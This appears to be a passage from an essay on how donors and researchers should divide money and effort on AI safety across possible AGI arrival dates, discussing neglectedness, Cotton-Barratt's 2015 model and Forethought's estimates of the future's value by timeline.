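Governments can work out how to verify a slowdown without agreeing to one. Inspectors would need reliable ways to tell whether a data center was training a large model, and developing these methods sacrifices very little compared with twelve years of delay. Even the short pause that Bostrom favors might depend on such inspections if American and Chinese companies reached AGI at about the same time and neither side trusted the other to stop.

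## Dividing people and money between early and late arrival

Research on verification, training for inspectors and studies of today's models all cost little compared with a twelve-year delay. But they compete for staff and money with each other and with malaria nets and cancer research. Anyone dividing a budget among them has to decide how much the choice should depend on when AGI might arrive.

### The usual test for choosing a cause

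Donors often compare causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how much good solving the whole problem would do, neglectedness is how little work others are doing on it, and tractability is how much of it extra work would solve. The charity evaluator GiveWell followed much the same plan in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), asking what the problem was, what a donor could do about it and who else was working on it.

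Multiplying the three parts gives the good that extra money does. Suppose solving 1 percent of a problem does $10 million worth of good (scale), and each 1 percent increase in spending solves a tenth of a percent of the problem (tractability). If people now spend $10 million, an extra $1 million is a 10 percent increase (neglectedness), so it solves 1 percent of the problem and does $10 million worth of good.

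None of these figures takes into account when the disaster is due, so the score is the same whether that is in three years or in sixty. Yet a donor can postpone funding work on the later disaster but not on the earlier one. If two causes score equally and only one has a deadline, a donor who hopes to fund both should start with that one.

A deadline also changes each part of the test. A donor preparing for AGI by 2030 has to multiply the scale of the problem by the chance that AGI arrives by then. Neglectedness depends on all the work people will do before the deadline, of which this year's may be a small part. Tractability depends on how well today's work will fit the problem when it arrives, which is harder to judge for distant dates.

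### How neglected AI safety is

In 2015, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the two main organizations working on the problem, each had about $1 million a year. Elon Musk had also given $10 million for research grants.

About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of the 1,100 did technical work, and the rest worked on policy, advocacy and related subjects. These estimates cover organizations that work on safety, so they miss many university researchers, and they probably include some people who spend much of their time on other things. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

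Money has grown faster. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the donation platform Manifund updates regularly, lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and will probably give in 2026. The figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. More than half of the 2026 total is expected to come from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

The 2026 total is less reliable than it looks. It counts some money twice because one funder gives through another. It also includes an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published its grants for making society more resilient to AI. Some grants pay for several years of work. For example, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes $68 million in funding for Epoch AI over three years.

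Even if the true figure is only $1 billion, it is more than 80 times what the two institutes and Musk's gift provided together. An extra dollar therefore increases funding by a much smaller proportion than it did in 2015, which weakens the case for giving on neglectedness alone. But AGI is probably closer now and researchers have much better systems to study, and both of these strengthen the case.

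Safety spending is still tiny next to the trillions of dollars that companies plan to spend on AI. At the 2026 rate, these funders would need about 540 years to spend $1 trillion. The comparison leaves out what the companies spend on their own safety teams. It also doesn't measure how much an extra dollar would achieve, which depends on whether good safety projects lack money.

Many AI safety funders seem to lack people more than money. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new colleague would probably distribute more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter doubted this and named five organizations that could use another $10 million. The grantmaker replied that some organizations could spend more, but not well enough to beat other uses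 of the money, while others were waiting for someone to review them.

### Why extra work may be worth more if AI comes early

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, makes an argument that centers on the total work done before AGI arrives. He assumes that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, that each extra year of work on a problem tends to achieve less than the one before, and that more people will work on AI safety in future. If AGI comes early, few people will have worked on the problem, so one more person makes a larger difference. Only people working now can prepare for an early arrival, while a late one leaves time for later generations to help.

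Cotton-Barratt assumes that each tenfold increase in total work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving the problem. This is a reasonable starting point when nobody knows whether a problem needs a hundred units of work or a million. Going from 100 units to 1,000 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, but takes a tenth of the work. The value of one more unit is therefore inversely proportional to the total.

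Suppose people will have done 1,000 units of work if AGI arrives early, which has a 20 percent chance, and 10,000 units if it arrives late, which has an 80 percent chance. The value of an extra unit is then proportional to

- early: 0.2 / 1,000 = 0.0002
- late: 0.8 / 10,000 = 0.00008

An additional unit of work aimed at the early date is worth 2.5 times as much as one aimed at the late date, even though early arrival is only a quarter as likely. Adding to the early work remains the better choice until that work reaches 2,500 units. With the original 1,000 units, an additional unit would be worth the same for either date if the chance of early arrival were about 9 percent.

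The full comparison also allows for how well today's work would suit each case:

early value / late value = (p<sub>E</sub> / p<sub>L</sub>) × (n<sub>E</sub> / n<sub>L</sub>) × (r<sub>L</sub> / r<sub>E</sub>)

Today's work on an early or late arrival is worth more if that arrival is likelier and the work would be more useful for it, and less if more total work will be done by then. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at his institute, counting the next 20 years as early and the following 50 as late. Their median answers were that an early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as a late one, that today's work would be 1.5 times as useful for it, and that the late case would receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates work on the early case was about three times as valuable.

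Individual estimates of how much more work the late case would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times. Cotton-Barratt warned that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion.

He also built a second model that favors the late case. In the first, work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. In the second, today's work attracts more work, and the field keeps growing exponentially. A field that is 1 percent larger today will still be 1 percent larger in forty years, and that 1 percent is worth the same whenever AGI arrives, so the total at the deadline no longer matters. Past work still matters because it determines how much effort a 1 percent increase takes. By the median estimate, people had done three times as much work on the late case as on the early one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on the late case was about 1.5 times as valuable.

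Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models. The models suggest that neither early nor late arrival should get all the resources, and that much of the value of preparing for a late arrival comes from attracting more people. He also suspected that people avoid preparing for an early arrival because they hate to look foolish. If the chance of an early arrival is 1 percent, someone who spends twenty years preparing for it has a 99 percent chance of seeming to have wasted them.

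### How far the argument can be trusted

The worked example depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. If the value of an extra unit fell with the square root of the total instead, the early figure would be 0.2 / √1,000, or about 0.0063, and the late one 0.8 / √10,000, or 0.008. The late case would be slightly better. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that a different rate could change his results substantially.

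The model may also be wrong about very hard problems. Someone who is sure that alignment takes at least 5,000 units of work should expect an extra unit to achieve nothing if AGI arrives when only 1,000 have been done. That person would do better to prepare for a late arrival or try to delay an early one.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) instead gives the guess that each year of research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, whether the year comes early or late. The easiest discoveries come first, but the number of researchers grows, and their work becomes more relevant as they learn what kind of system AGI will be. The guess is that these effects roughly cancel out. But if ten times as many people worked in the later year, each would contribute a tenth as much on average.

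A reader of Ord's essay for Forethought expects work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if AGI takes longer, and work aimed at long timelines to be less useful if AGI comes soon. This would strengthen the case for preparing for an early arrival. If a unit of work aimed at the early case kept half its value in the late one, its total value in the example would be 0.0002 + 0.00004 = 0.00024, three times that of a unit that helps only in the late case.

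The researchers' estimates from 2015 are also out of date. Their early period runs until 2035, and many forecasters now think AGI is quite likely to arrive by then, which makes work on the early case more valuable. But the field has grown faster than a small group of academics might have expected, and work on the early case is less valuable if money and people arrive in time to help with it.

Much of the new money may come too late for that. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, modeled donations from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. In the central scenario, yearly funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, because both can then sell shares. The field can effectively use only $0.92 billion of this in the first year and cannot absorb the full amount until 2033. About $20 billion would remain unspent in the meantime.

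Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and its starting point of $220 million in 2025 is based on a much narrower definition of AI safety than Manifund's total. The size of the jump depends on share prices and on what a few donors decide. But if anything like it happens, donations will be scarce before 2028 and plentiful afterward. A safety organization that hires and trains staff now would be ready to use the later money. Coefficient Giving gives the same reason for spending quickly. It argues that money today is worth more to organizations than money in two years because they need time to hire and plan.

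### Whether the future is worth more if AI comes later

Cotton-Barratt's model compares how far extra work reduces the risk for each possible date of AGI's arrival, and assumes that avoiding disaster is equally valuable whenever AGI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions that assumption. It defines leverage as the amount of good that extra work does if AI arrives at a given date, regardless of how likely that date is.

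The note compares three dates by which AI might do all AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. The leverage of work to prevent an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future without one. That value might be lower if AI reaches that point in 2027, because a sudden advance could let a few people seize power before institutions could react. It might also be lower if the date is 2045, because China is then more likely to lead and, according to the note, more likely to concentrate power in very few hands.

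The note's two authors, named in its appendix as Mia and Will, each estimated this value by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability assumes that no AI takeover happens and that the steps above it have gone well. The table lists Mia's estimates first.

| Chance of success | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of the world by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
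| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered disease | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding later mistakes in developing or combining those values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| **Value of the future** | **0.21 / 0.044** | **0.27 / 0.068** | **0.14 / 0.043** |

On this scale, 1 is the best achievable future and 0 is an AI takeover. Will's values are much lower than Mia's, mainly because he thinks few people have values that would lead to the best outcomes. But his pessimism applies to every date, so it has little effect on the comparison between them. Mia's figures make the future about 30 percent more valuable if AI arrives in 2035 than in 2027, and Will's make it about 50 percent more valuable. (Mia's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, not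 0.14, but this doesn't affect the comparison of 2027 with 2035.)

If arrival in 2027 and arrival in 2035 are equally likely, someone should prepare for 2027 only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by at least 30 to 50 percent more in that case. A researcher who could lower the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would have to lower it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. If these were the early and late dates in the example with 1,000 and 10,000 units of work, the early case would still have an advantage, but it would shrink from 2.5 times to between 1.7 and 1.9 times.

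### Different advice for different people

Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy makers can probably achieve much more if general intelligence arrives early, because they can start work immediately and few other people can. It advises them to prepare for an early arrival.

Forethought advises funders differently, suggesting that they concentrate on dates closer to 2035. New organizations cannot usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two, because they have to find and train staff first. If AI advances more slowly, funders may also be able to pay for large amounts of AI labor that people can still control. Funders may still need to make some first grants now, so that the organizations receiving them can be large by 2035.

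People who try to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups or helping societies reason better, should tentatively concentrate on arrival dates around 2045. Their work does little good if AI takes over anyway, and Forethought thinks a takeover is less likely if there is more time to prepare. If the chance of avoiding a takeover were 60 percent for arrival in 2027 and 90 percent for arrival in 2045, the same improvement to society would be worth 1.5 times as much in the later case. However, people worried about AI safety have close ties to today's leading companies, and might have much less influence by 2045 if governments or Chinese companies were in charge.

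The authors have serious doubts about their numbers. They call several of them "illegible guesses" and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 look best. They originally expected the future to be most valuable on long timelines. They also think some of their simplifying assumptions are too strong, including that any one of the failures in the table would destroy most of the future's value.

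The table gives another reason for caution. The note names extreme concentration of power as the main reason the future is worth less on short timelines, but in the first row, 2035 is only 5 to 8 percent better than 2027. Most of the difference comes from the two rows about values, where evidence is weakest, although less extreme concentration of power also affects those rows. One reader objected that the authors barely explain why the United States would lose its lead, which matters a great deal for their view of 2045. They do mention that China might learn to make advanced chips and could expand its industry faster.

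The note's method is more reliable than its 30 to 50 percent figure. It multiplies the chance of success at one task by the chance that the others also go well. The figure is too uncertain to determine how anyone should use their career or money. A researcher's skills, or how soon a grant could have an effect, could easily matter more.

Coefficient Giving prepares for transformative AI on several possible timelines. One team plans for its arrival within the next few years, while the other AI teams work on particular subjects and hedge across dates. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization for alignment research. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution argues that it is time to start automating alignment research because AI can now make real progress on theoretical problems. That plan would be useful if AGI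 came soon, and the organization could continue if it didn't.

### What to fund if AGI is at least twenty years off

Someone who thinks AGI is more than twenty years away should still fund work that takes a long time to pay off. Forethought's examples include introducing students to the field, supporting candidates for junior political offices who may later reach senior ones, and helping build a community of safety researchers in China. Twenty years is long enough for a student to become a senior researcher and train others. The careers organization 80,000 Hours, in *AI safety fieldbuilding*, calls fieldbuilding badly neglected because many qualified people prefer to do research themselves.

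Someone with long timelines can leave most research on the details of current models to others. But hardly anyone can rule out an early arrival. If the chance of an early arrival is 5 percent, and people will have done 1,000 units of work by an early date and 10,000 by a late one, a unit that helped only in the early case would be worth about half as much as one that helped only in the late case. A unit that helped equally in both would be worth about 1.5 times as much as the late-only unit. People with long timelines should therefore favor projects useful at either date, such as training people who can move to a new problem if AI changes.

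Funders can also save money for later, but savings can disappear. By 2021, donors connected with effective altruism had committed about $46 billion to various causes. About $16.5 billion of this was wealth from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concluded that the main funders, among which it counted FTX's foundation, should probably spend more right away.

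### What to give up if AGI is likely within five years

Someone who expects AGI within five years should give up most projects that cannot help before then, such as persuading schoolchildren to enter the field, backing a first-time candidate for a state legislature or building an endowment for the 2040s. They should also plan how to reduce the risk with existing methods instead of waiting for a complete theory of alignment. Forethought considers this planning most valuable on short timelines.

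People who expect AGI within five years need not give up every slow project, because they aren't certain of it. Someone who is 70 percent sure should give a six-year project no more than a 30 percent chance of finishing in time. The project is then worth choosing only if finishing in time would do more than three times as much good as something that helps right away. Few projects meet that standard, but starting an organization that later trains hundreds of researchers might.

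The same reasoning applies to education. Someone about to begin a six-year doctorate should probably look for a job or a research fellowship in AI safety instead, although many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. A student with one year left should probably finish, since the degree would be useful for most of the five years and for much longer if AGI came late.
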